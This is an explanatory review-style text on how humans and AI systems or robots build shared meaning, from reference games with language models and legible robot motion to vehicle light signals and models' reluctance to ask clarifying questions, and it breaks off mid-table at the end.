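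Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results show that a gap can arise even when neither partner has trouble perceiving the items. Llama received each item's shape, colour and number as text, and people can easily see these features. The mixed pairs still fell behind, possibly because the program hid the words the model most needed to remember.

A second explanation is that speaking takes a model no effort, so it has no incentive to look for shorter names. This accounts well for GPT-5's long messages but poorly for its partners' errors. When Jones and colleagues made the messages short, accuracy hardly changed. In Vaduguru and colleagues' study, the wordier speaker was more accurate. Long messages may still do harm indirectly, by making names harder to remember and by encouraging the person to write more.

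The third explanation is that models fail to build on what has already worked with a person. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, descriptions usually stayed closer to the previous one if it had succeeded. This was true when people described figures to each other or to GPT-5, and when GPT-5 described them to its copy, but not clearly true when GPT-5 described them to a person. GPT-5.2's tendency to add details to successful descriptions also supports this explanation. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* likewise reports that AI agents can succeed in reference games without settling on names particular to a partner.

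A program could keep an explicit record of names that partners have agreed on, are still negotiating or have ruled out. Bingham (2026), in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, tested such a program on recordings of human games. Its first choice from a single description was right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 77 to 80 per cent for people, so keeping a record isn't enough if the program can't interpret the description.

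Jones and colleagues' second prompt weakens the case for the third explanation. The prompt dealt with length, style and reuse together, and GPT-5 did stay closer to descriptions that had worked, but this closed only a little of the wide gap between mixed pairs and human pairs. Some difference in interpretation is therefore the most likely main cause, though the evidence comes from one model and one kind of picture. A more direct test would have the model repeat, word for word, whatever description last worked with the same person. If the pair still fell behind, the model's failure to reuse names could not be the cause.

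### When several AIs join a group

A person in a group with several copies of a model may face pressure to adopt the model's way of describing things. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a single tangram. In each of 40 rounds, group members met in random pairs and each described the figure. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar it was to their own. The AI members ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

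| Share of AI members | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

Groups with few or many AI members agreed more than groups in between, but they settled on different kinds of description. When 12.5 per cent of members were AI, about 80 per cent of expressions in the final descriptions were analogies, and common words included "rabbit" and "sit". With 75 per cent, 5 per cent were analogies, and "triangle" and "square" were common. The AI members had an advantage because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did.

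When a third of the members were AI, telling the AI members to adopt more of their partners' wording didn't significantly change how far the group agreed. Telling them to keep to their own wording reduced agreement by about 10 per cent. A smaller version of the model disrupted groups less, and their similarity reached 0.73 instead of 0.53. These scores measure only how similar the descriptions were. Nobody had to use a description to pick out a figure, so a group could agree on one that would be no use to a newcomer.

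### When to accept a partner's name

The AI members in those groups had no explicit rule for when to give up their own wording. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, using a game that relied less on words. A person and a computer sorted ten notched circles into up to three groups, using only the names A, B and C, which had no meaning at the start. The person could see each circle's brightness, size and notch angle, but not its colour. The computer had numbers for brightness and colour, but not for size or angle, so neither could sort the circles reliably alone.

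In each turn, one partner proposed a name for a circle and the other accepted or rejected it. Both knew which circle they were discussing, so they didn't have to identify it, only to agree on its name. The computer accepted a proposal with probability

*r* = min(1, P(*c* | *s**) / P(*c* | *s*))

*c* is the category in which the computer has privately placed the circle, *s* is the name it currently uses for that circle, and *s** is the proposed name. P(*c* | *s*) is the probability that a circle called *s* belongs to that category, judging by the names so far.

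Suppose the computer has put a circle in its "bluish" category. It estimates that 60 per cent of circles called B are bluish, compared with 20 per cent of those called A. If it currently calls the circle B and the person proposes A, it accepts with probability 0.2/0.6, or one time in three. In the reverse case the ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3, so it always accepts. The computer therefore favours names that fit its estimates but sometimes accepts one that doesn't, because the person may have noticed something it can't detect.

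This is a version of Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a statistical method that samples possible answers in proportion to their probability. If both partners follow the rule and keep updating their categories, in theory their names will come to reflect the combined evidence, even though neither sees what the other observes. Nobody taught the people the rule, but their decisions to accept or reject names tended to follow it.

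In the experiment, 69 participants each played 200 turns with one of three versions of the computer. The researchers scored how well the computer's names matched the true groups, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. They also estimated which names the combined evidence supported and measured how closely the computer's names agreed with those.

| How the computer treated the person's names | Match with the true groups | Agreement with the combined evidence |
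|---|---|---|
| Followed the rule | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Always accepted | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Always rejected | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The computer clearly gained from accepting names at least some of the time. The evidence that it needed this particular rule is much weaker, because the rule's advantage over always accepting was small enough to be due to chance. People's sorting improved only slightly with the rule, from 0.44 to 0.49. The game involved only three names and no intent, but it shows a person and a machine giving meaning to arbitrary signals while observing different things.

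### Telling a partner what to build

Intent matters more when one partner has to tell the other what to make. In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, Maeda, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) studied 20 pairs of people, with the partners in separate rooms. The instructor saw a virtual tower of three blocks through a headset and recorded spoken instructions with hand movements. The builder heard the recording, saw the instructor's moving hands overlaid on the table and built the tower from real blocks. Three towers each appeared four times, in different positions and orientations.

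The share of successful builds rose from 74 per cent in the first repetition to 98 per cent in the fourth, while instructions became shorter. At first, instructors explained where to put each block, often adding a name for the whole tower near the end, such as "C" or "L". Later they started with the name. In the first repetition, 19 of 20 builders placed the blocks one by one, but by the fourth, 11 put the whole tower together before placing it.

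Instructors kept gesturing as the names became familiar. They increasingly used both speech and gesture to show a tower's position and orientation, which kept changing. For single blocks, many instead shifted to saying "here" or "this way" and showing the rest with their hands.

Maeda and colleagues built a computer model of this by extending the rational speech act model to two channels. A simulated instructor chooses the message with the highest

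usefulness = β × information − cost of words − cost of gestures

Information is how confidently a literal-minded builder could work out each step, and β is the weight the instructor gives to information. At first the agents don't know which name goes with which of the five groups of blocks, so there are 120 possible codes. They learn from each tower which codes remain plausible. In simulations, they learned names for whole towers and reproduced the changes in how people divided information between speech and gesture.

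The researchers intend the model as a step towards AI partners that can learn such habits, but they tested it only with simulated agents. Of the 20 real instructors, 8 moved towards vague words with gestures when explaining where a block should go, while 4 moved towards words alone. An AI builder that relied mainly on speech would do well with those four but miss much of what the eight wanted.

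## Can a machine's movements and lights show what it will do?

A machine can often show what it is about to do by the way it starts to move, even to people who have never seen one like it. Lights are easier to understand once someone has explained them, but people who have learned to trust a light may act on it even when it is wrong. In one simulator experiment, 35 per cent of pedestrians walked into the road in front of a car that kept going after its light signalled that it would stop.

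These experiments come closer than the tangram and basket games to testing whether a person can read intent, because the person has to predict the machine's next action in time to respond.

### Inferring a goal from half a movement

Roboticists call a movement legible if someone watching can tell its goal early and with confidence, meaning that P(goal | path) is high. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes this from predictability, P(path | goal), which is how well a movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. When a robot arm reaches for a cup, the most predictable path is usually the shortest, but a longer path may be more legible.

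The observer needs no code for this, only the expectation that the robot won't waste movement. If a path makes sense as a way to the left cup but would be a detour on the way to the right one, the robot is probably reaching for the left. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, write the observer's belief in a goal *g* as

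P(*g* | path so far) = e^(−C(*g*)/λ) / Σ e^(−C(*g′*)/λ)

C(*g*) is the cost of reaching *g* given the path so far, and the sum runs over all the goals the observer is considering. λ measures inattention. As λ increases, the observer comes closer to considering all goals equally likely.

Suppose two cups stand on a table, 40 cm in front of a robot's hand. One is 10 cm to the left of straight ahead and the other 10 cm to the right, and the robot's target is the left one. The cost is the distance travelled so far plus the straight distance left to the cup. The distance travelled is the same for both cups, so it cancels out:

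P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(distance to right cup − distance to left cup)/λ))

Before the hand moves, the observer gives each cup a probability of 50 per cent. The hand could then go straight to the left cup, or it could swing out first, reaching 10, 15 and 15 cm left of centre after moving 10, 20 and 30 cm forward, and then curve back in. With λ at 5 cm, the observer's probability for the left cup grows as follows.

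| Distance moved forward | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 58% | 77% |
| 20 cm | 71% | 91% |
| 30 cm | 88% | 96% |

At the first point on the curved path, for example, the left cup is 30 cm away and the right cup is 36 cm away, which gives 1/(1 + e^(−6/5)), or 77 per cent.

The legibility score averages this belief over the whole movement, giving more weight to the early part. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives it as

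legibility = ∫ P(*g** | path up to *t*) f(*t*) d*t* / ∫ f(*t*) d*t*

Here *g** is the true goal and f(*t*) is the weight at time *t*. If the three points in the table have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the straight path scores 0.67 and the curved one 0.85. The curved path is about 5 cm longer, but it makes the goal clear sooner. A distracted observer gains less from the curve. With λ at 20 cm, belief in the left cup at the halfway point is 55 per cent for the straight path and 64 per cent for the curved one.

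In this example, the score keeps rising as the hand swings further out, because the imaginary observer considers only two cups. A real observer might think the arm was reaching for something else or was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how surprising a path could be. In their tests with novices, exaggeration made the robot's goal clearer up to this limit, but beyond it the movement confused people and made them less sure what the robot intended. The earlier experiments by Dragan and colleagues had confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict.

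In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) found that simulated agents chasing a target in teams can also learn to signal by where they move.

A robot can use the same technique to show its guess about what someone else wants. In shared control, a person steers a robot while the robot guesses the person's goal and helps. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that moves to make its guess obvious, sometimes veering slightly off the direct path at first. Users who could see that it had guessed correctly let it take over sooner. This cut their effort by 47 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent with a physical robot.

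### Which side will it pass on?

Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor already knows roughly where it is going, since there are only two ends, but needs to know which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues tested this with a wheeled robot that drove up and down a hallway while people walked the other way and put coloured stickers on a pad at each end. In some trials the robot moved to make its destination clear, and in others to make its passing side clear.

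The 45 people in the first study moved more smoothly when the robot showed which side it would pass on, particularly if it kept updating its choice as they approached. They also found it more competent and less tiring to deal with. The value of legible movement therefore depends on which intent the designer chooses to show. Here, showing the destination, the obvious choice, was less useful than showing the passing side.

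Many people habitually pass on a particular side, so the robot in this study wasn't relying on movement alone. Goyal and colleagues discuss this habit as a possible influence on their results. A robot needs to signal less when it follows such a habit than when it breaks it.

A second study, also with 45 people, added a distraction. Legible motion still helped people move smoothly, but it didn't consistently improve their ratings of the robot. They may have adjusted to its movements without giving them much attention, which would be useful in a busy station, where few people watch the robots closely.

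### Lights, words and brakes

A driverless car can't wave a pedestrian across, so designers have tried adding lights, symbols, text and faces to the outside. But pedestrians can already tell a good deal from how a car brakes. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that when a car slowed down early, people understood that it would give way and started crossing sooner. Late, abrupt braking seemed aggressive and reduced their trust.

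According to the same review, people still use the car's movement to decide when to cross, though they say they would like displays too. Displays made them feel safer and more willing to cross. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reports that displays are particularly useful when a car is moving slowly or its intent is unclear. A car moving at walking pace, for example, could be about to stop or about to speed up.

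A flashing light might mean "I'm stopping for you" or "look out, I'm coming through". Experimenters often avoid this ambiguity by explaining the light first. *eHMI for All* (2026), which tested pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, told participants that a strip of lights would blink when the car intended to let them cross. Such experiments show how well people use a code they have just learned, which is much easier than understanding a signal that nobody has explained.

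In *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), people understood an automated car better when it had a display. After an explanation of the display, they found it easier to tell what the car intended and predict what it would do.

Text needs less explanation, but on a busy road it is not always clear what the text refers to. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, had 45 people, all in their twenties and mostly postgraduates, cross a virtual street with two lanes of driverless cars. Only the cars in one lane gave way. Some cars displayed advice to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), some displayed what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), and some had no display. These were the average waits before crossing.

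| Which cars had displays | "Walk" or "Stop" | "Braking" or "Driving" |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer lane only | 7.6 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| Farther lane only | 9.1 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| Both lanes | 13.6 seconds | 15.0 seconds |

People waited 11.7 seconds without any displays, less with one display, and longer with two. Ye and colleagues take the longer waits as a sign of mental strain, and people did report a higher workload with displays in both lanes. But one lane of cars was not going to stop, so some of the extra waiting may have been sensible.

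"Braking" is a report about one car, while "Walk" is an instruction, which is the same difference as between the two readings of Paul Revere's lantern. A pedestrian can easily take "Walk" to cover the whole road. People found "Walk" and "Stop" more useful and satisfying, but these instructions were also more likely to mislead them when a car in one lane gave way and a car in the other did not.

Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time looking at and waiting for the cars that weren't stopping. By this measure, a display on the nearer cars led people to neglect the farther lane in 22.5 per cent of cases. However, a display that works well also shortens waits, so some of these people may have judged the traffic quickly and correctly.

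### When the light and the car disagree

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues tested what people do when a display is plainly wrong. Sixty people at the University of Leeds each faced 50 approaching cars in a room-sized simulator where they could physically walk across a virtual road. Some cars had a band of white light that pulsed when they were giving way. The researchers told everyone what the light meant and that a car without it might or might not stop.

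In the first 36 trials, each person saw the light come on 18 times, and the car gave way each time. In the next trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car carried on at 30 miles per hour. Anyone watching its speed had just under three seconds to notice that it wasn't slowing down. Twenty-one participants (35%) walked onto the road.

The same people had almost never stepped out in front of a car that kept its speed and showed no light. They could read the car's movement, but many stopped relying on it once they had a signal that was easier to see and had always been accurate.

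Half the participants had learned with a light that came on a second before the car began to brake, and the other half with one that came on a second after. When the light worked, people crossed sooner with the early one. When it failed, Kaleefathullah and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how likely people were to walk out, although they had expected the early-light group to do so more because it had got used to acting before the car slowed down.

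After the failure, people trusted the car less and thought the situation much riskier. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, trust also fell sharply when a car showed the wrong symbol, but it recovered as soon as the symbols were right again.

A light can mislead even when it works properly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might stop for another pedestrian or an obstacle further down the road. The light would then be accurate, but someone standing closer could think it was meant for them. Braking is also ambiguous, but a car that is slowing down has at least begun to do what it signals, whereas a light can come on without the car doing anything else.

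### A colour for self-driving cars

If people have to learn what a light means, it would help if every car used the same one. The most advanced attempt at a shared signal is a turquoise lamp that shows when a computer is driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first recommended such lamps in 2019 and revised its guidance, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp*, in December 2025. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Mercedes already uses the colour on cars that can drive themselves in some conditions, and at least one Chinese developer uses something similar.

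The choice of colour is a convention in Lewis's sense, but it isn't completely arbitrary. Mercedes-Benz, which has permission to use the lamps in California and Nevada, says turquoise is easy to see and hard to confuse with traffic lights or emergency vehicle lights. Turquoise stands out, like the odd lever in other-play, because other colours already have other uses.

A United Nations task force is trying to turn the recommendation into a rule. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a draft written in June by an international group of vehicle lighting experts, would make turquoise lamps compulsory at the front and rear. They would come on automatically, only while the car was driving itself, and nobody could switch them on or off by hand. If drivers could turn the lamps on themselves, the lamps would soon stop being a reliable sign that the car was driving itself.

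The details were still open in late 2026. UNECE's *AV signalling* (2026), a July list of questions for governments, includes whether the lamps should stay on when a car is parked and whether the rule should cover farm vehicles. In mid-November, GTB was still raising points about how bright the lamps should be and from which angles they should be visible.

Even a finished rule would leave most of pedestrians' problem unsolved, because a turquoise lamp indicates who is driving, not what the car will do. UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a proposal from September, would ban flashing and allow changes in brightness only to dim the lamp at night, so the lamp would look the same whether the car is about to stop or accelerate. A steady lamp can still serve the proposal's stated aims, which are public acceptance, easier policing and letting emergency vehicles through.

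Knowing that a computer is driving could still help pedestrians know what to expect, if driverless cars behave consistently enough. It could also make people careless. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite a study of a display that showed when a car was driving itself. Some participants later worried that pedestrians would trust such cars too much and pay less attention to them.

### Cars that have to read people

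Machines also have to understand the signals people use to direct traffic, such as cones, hand gestures and parked vehicles. Three Waymo taxis drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026, the day before another edged towards the patrol cars on Interstate 280. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited both incidents when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets, though it said neither incident had caused a collision or an injury.

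This was the second such halt in 2026. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction and some corrective measures, but the department said the cars kept entering construction zones. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo's crash record is much better than this might suggest. Sataua cites company figures showing that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, its cars had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than comparable human drivers. These results are compatible because avoiding a pedestrian mainly requires a car to predict where that person will be, while respecting a roadblock requires it to understand what someone wants it to do, even when there is a gap it could safely drive through.

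The patrol cars are the harder case, because the usual thing to do about a slow vehicle on a freeway is to overtake it. Suppose that only one slow vehicle in 100 is holding traffic back on purpose. Suppose also that patrol cars weave across the lanes in 90 per cent of the cases where they are doing this, and that other slow vehicles weave 0.1 per cent of the time. Once the vehicle ahead starts weaving, the probability that it is holding traffic back on purpose is

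(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.90

A car that treated the weaving as bad driving rather than a message would leave the probability at 1 per cent and look for a way past. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the car's response depends on recognising that a movement is a signal. This recognition was also the hardest part of the embodied communication game.

Hand gestures add further problems because a car that recognises a wave still has to work out whether the person has any authority over traffic and whether the wave is meant for it or for the van behind.

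Legible motion could help here for the same reason it helped people share control of a robot. If a car begins to slow down as soon as it interprets a gesture as "stop", the person can see how it interpreted the gesture and has time to correct it. The taxi on Interstate 280 accidentally gave the officers this chance by creeping forward.

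## Do more capable AI systems misread people less often?

More capable AI systems are usually better at inferring what someone meant, but there is little evidence that they are better at noticing when a message omits something they need. Some also process words and pictures in a less humanlike way than weaker models do. None of the studies comparing models on these abilities tests newly invented signals, so they provide only indirect evidence about people and machines that share no conventions.

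Suppose the road worker tells a delivery robot to "leave it by the door". The robot has to infer that "it" means the parcel and not the trolley. If the building has two doors, the robot also has to notice that it doesn't know which one the worker means. And it has to see the building much as the worker does, or it may count a shutter as a door. A system could improve at one of these abilities and not the others.

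### Inferring what was meant

Larger models are generally better at working out what people imply. In *DRInQ* (2026), a test of implied meaning in conversation, GPT-5-nano was right 41 per cent of the time, GPT-5-mini 71 per cent and GPT-4o 82 per cent. GPT-4o is the oldest of the three, so newer models don't always score better. Prompts that guided the models' reasoning raised GPT-5-nano's score to 73 per cent and GPT-5-mini's to 81 per cent, but hardly affected larger models.

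*PragReST* (2026) describes a way to train models in this kind of inference, in which they consider what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. The robot used the same reasoning to work out that a raised palm probably meant "wait". Earlier studies had found several other things that help, including step-by-step reasoning and training models to follow instructions, according to *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025).

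But inference can't recover information that isn't there. If the worker is equally likely to mean either door, the best possible guess is right half the time. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks that AI agents could otherwise do. Claude Opus 4.5 completed all 100 of the original tool-use tasks at least once in three tries, but only 47 per cent of the incomplete versions. It completed 92 per cent when the missing information was background knowledge, such as the meaning of jargon, though few tasks were of this kind. When the missing information was a rule or a threshold, it completed 37 per cent. Letting the model question a simulated user raised its overall score from 47 to 78 per cent.

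### Noticing that something is missing

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest comparison across model generations. Each of its 210 questions describes an obscure target using only features it shares with something better known. A model could search the web, answer, or ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who had the missing details. GPT-5 scored highest of the 17 models, answering 14 per cent of the questions correctly. It answered 68 per cent correctly when given the details at the start.

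Over 15 months, scores on a separate test of complete search questions rose from about 10 to 70 per cent, while scores on the ambiguous questions stayed between 6 and 14 per cent. This contrast is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers rewrote any question that at least two of three capable models could answer without asking anything, which removed most of the benefit of better guessing.

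Many models didn't ask enough questions. In a smaller test, GPT-5's score rose from 20 to 40 per cent when it had to ask at least eight. But asking often isn't sufficient, since GPT-4o-mini asked questions in 74 per cent of its turns and scored only 7 per cent.

Newer models have the same difficulty. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, gave 11 models 211 search tasks, mostly in Chinese, with up to three ambiguous points in each. The best model completed 43 per cent of them. With a reminder that a request might be ambiguous, ten of the models scored an average of 65 out of 100 for detecting ambiguity, up from 45, but they completed only 34 per cent of the tasks, up from 29. Without the reminder, Qwen3.6-Max asked only about one question in every 14 tasks, though 95 per cent of its questions were good, so a model can be good at asking questions and still rarely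 notice that it needs to ask one.

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) made two vaguer versions of each of 250 real requests to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points might become a request for help working on the article. None of the seven models tested asked a question in response to more than 11 per cent of the vague requests. When only the goal was unclear, GPT-5.4 asked a question in 1.6 per cent of cases and Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, in 1.2 per cent.

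The researchers then tried to make one model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more.

| Qwen3.5-27B | Asked when the goal was unclear | Asked when details were missing too | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt to ask questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to ask useful questions | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Zhang and colleagues take the result of the prompt as evidence of a hidden ability. The last column makes this doubtful, because the prompted model asked about complete requests almost as often as vague ones. The prompt led it to ask more questions without making it much better at telling when they were necessary. Training did teach it to tell when to ask, at least for requests like those in its training data. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, the trained model asked for clarification only 16 per cent of the time, up from 1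 per cent.

A model that rarely asks clarifying questions doesn't necessarily misread people often. People often prefer a quick guess they can correct, and the larger commercial models' guesses covered more of what users wanted than the open models' did.

### How much the set-up matters

Agents ask more often when they have a tool for asking, but the rate varies widely even for the same model. Both Pu and colleagues and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents such a tool and used incomplete tasks from a simulated software company.

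| Model | Runs with a question, Pu and colleagues | Runs with a question, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 0% |

The models rank in the same order in both studies, but Sonnet 4.5 seems inclined to ask questions in one and reluctant in the other. Pu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs when told the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told the user was busy. According to the language model that assessed the questions, GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38 per cent of the runs in which it asked anything.

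Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested whether the models that do best with complete instructions also do best with incomplete ones. They gave five models several versions of 48 tasks, in which the goal, the background or the rules were either ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna ranked in the top two with complete instructions but in the bottom two with incomplete ones, succeeding 17 and 14 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Agents that stopped to ask a question got no reply, which could have penalised cautious models, but the ranking stayed the same when the researchers estimated how much replies would have helped.

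Answers would have produced an estimated gain of 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but only 3 points when the rules were missing. This makes sense because an agent can tell that it has no goal, but has little reason to ask about a rule it has never heard of.

### Does longer reasoning make models ask?

Extra training in reasoning seemed to make models more likely to answer when they lacked the necessary facts. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no definite answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog of unknown weight. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters held back from answering about equally often. Two models with extra training in reasoning held back 24 per cent less, on average, than the versions without it. They often invented the missing facts, even when their written reasoning included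 doubts.

All those models are now old, and the loss may have come from the way developers rewarded reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different reward makes reasoning models better at abstaining when a task is underspecified. But in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test with ambiguous programming requests, reasoning improved the code without making models ask more questions, and nearly all of them asked fewer than the task required.

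One possible explanation is that models detect the ambiguity but don't act on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models questions such as who played Annie, a role that different actresses have played in different films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. But when the models were just given the questions to answer, even the one that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 per cent of the time.

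The gap is real but smaller than it looks, because many of the models also labeled clear questions ambiguous. A model that labels most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones even if it can't tell them from clear ones. Su and Cardie suggest that training does little to encourage models to express doubt, because it rewards answers that people find helpful.

### Stronger models can be less like people

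Readers tend to slow down at words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

If a model gives a word a probability of 1/8, the word has a surprisal of 3 bits, and if it gives the word 1/2, the surprisal is 1 bit. Suppose a small model gives a rare name 1/8 and a large model gives it 1/2. If readers slow down at the name as much as they usually do for a 3-bit word, the large model predicts their reading time less accurately than the small one, even though it predicts the text better.

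Early studies found that better language models also fitted people's reading times better, according to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026). The trend reversed as models grew. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) traces this finding to a 2022 study of GPT-2 models and extends it to brain scans. The usual explanation is that larger models learn to predict rare words far better than people can. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models also underestimate how long people take to read names.

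The mismatch may lie mainly in a model's final output. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) examined predictions at each layer of 30 models and found that the middle layers fitted reading times better than the last one. However, *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that this analysis picked the best layer for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data, which makes a good fit easier to find.

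Vision models show a similar pattern. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) compared several hundred image-recognition networks, about 30 per cent of which were as accurate as people. Among the less accurate networks, those that recognised images better also matched activity in primate brains more closely, but the most accurate networks were poor models of primate vision. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) cites other research in which the match levelled off instead of falling, as well as work in which larger models were no better at matching people's judgements of which pictures look alike.

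Developers can correct some of this. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes methods that train vision models on human judgements of similarity. The trained models judge similarity more as people do, and can also perform slightly better on other tasks.

It isn't clear how much these differences contribute to misreadings. They could help explain why GPT-5 listed triangles where its human partners saw dancers. But a system can predict people without resembling them. For example, a model could learn which words slow readers down and take that into account, even if it had no trouble with those words.

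### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A machine that misreads a signal might misread it the same way every time or differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference for errors in general. They had models answer each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

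incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose three robots each see the road worker's signal for "wait" ten times. One way to score them is to give the right reading a target of 1 and the other two readings a target of 0, then add up the squared differences between each answer and these targets. A wrong answer therefore has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. Robot C misreads the signal as "pass" once in ten times, so its average error is 0.2. Its average answer is 0.9 for "wait" and 0.1 for "pass", so its squared bias is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The remaining 0.18 is variance.

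| Robot | Reads "wait" | Reads "pass" | Reads "turn back" | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 55% |
| C | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Robot C is the most incoherent and by far the most reliable. High incoherence means only that the remaining errors follow no fixed pattern.

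Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared different answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were much more incoherent. But allowing a model to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in most cases.

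Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers helped, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged.

These results don't show whether larger models misread people more or less often. The exam questions and programming tasks had known right answers, and a model could fail them without misunderstanding what anyone wanted. A model might also misread an ambiguous instruction the same way every time, and that error would count as bias.

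The distinction still matters for repairing misreadings. The worker could work around robot A's misreading by using a different signal for "wait". Robot B has no code to learn, but a program could have it interpret the signal several times and ask the worker if the answers differed. The same check would never catch robot A's misreading. There is some evidence that incomplete instructions produce varied results. In Huang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three runs on 40 per cent of the incomplete tasks, but all three times on only 11 per cent. Some of that variation probably came from ordinary mistakes.

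### Reading in more than was there

A system that reasons more about people can also see messages where they intended none. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied robots that learn what people want by watching them. A literal person just does the task, while a pedagogic person does it in a way that teaches the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

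In one of their examples, a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

Suppose the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and the robot sees someone take the pavement. The literal robot calculates a 1/3 chance that the grass is allowed, because (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3. The pedagogic robot calculates a zero chance, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed.

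Suppose crossing the grass earns 6 points if it is allowed and loses 12 if it isn't. Going round earns nothing, and asking first costs 1 point. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot expects 6 × 1/3 − 1 = 1 point from asking, so it asks. The pedagogic robot sees no need to ask, so it goes round. These are the average scores.

| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 3 | 1.5 |
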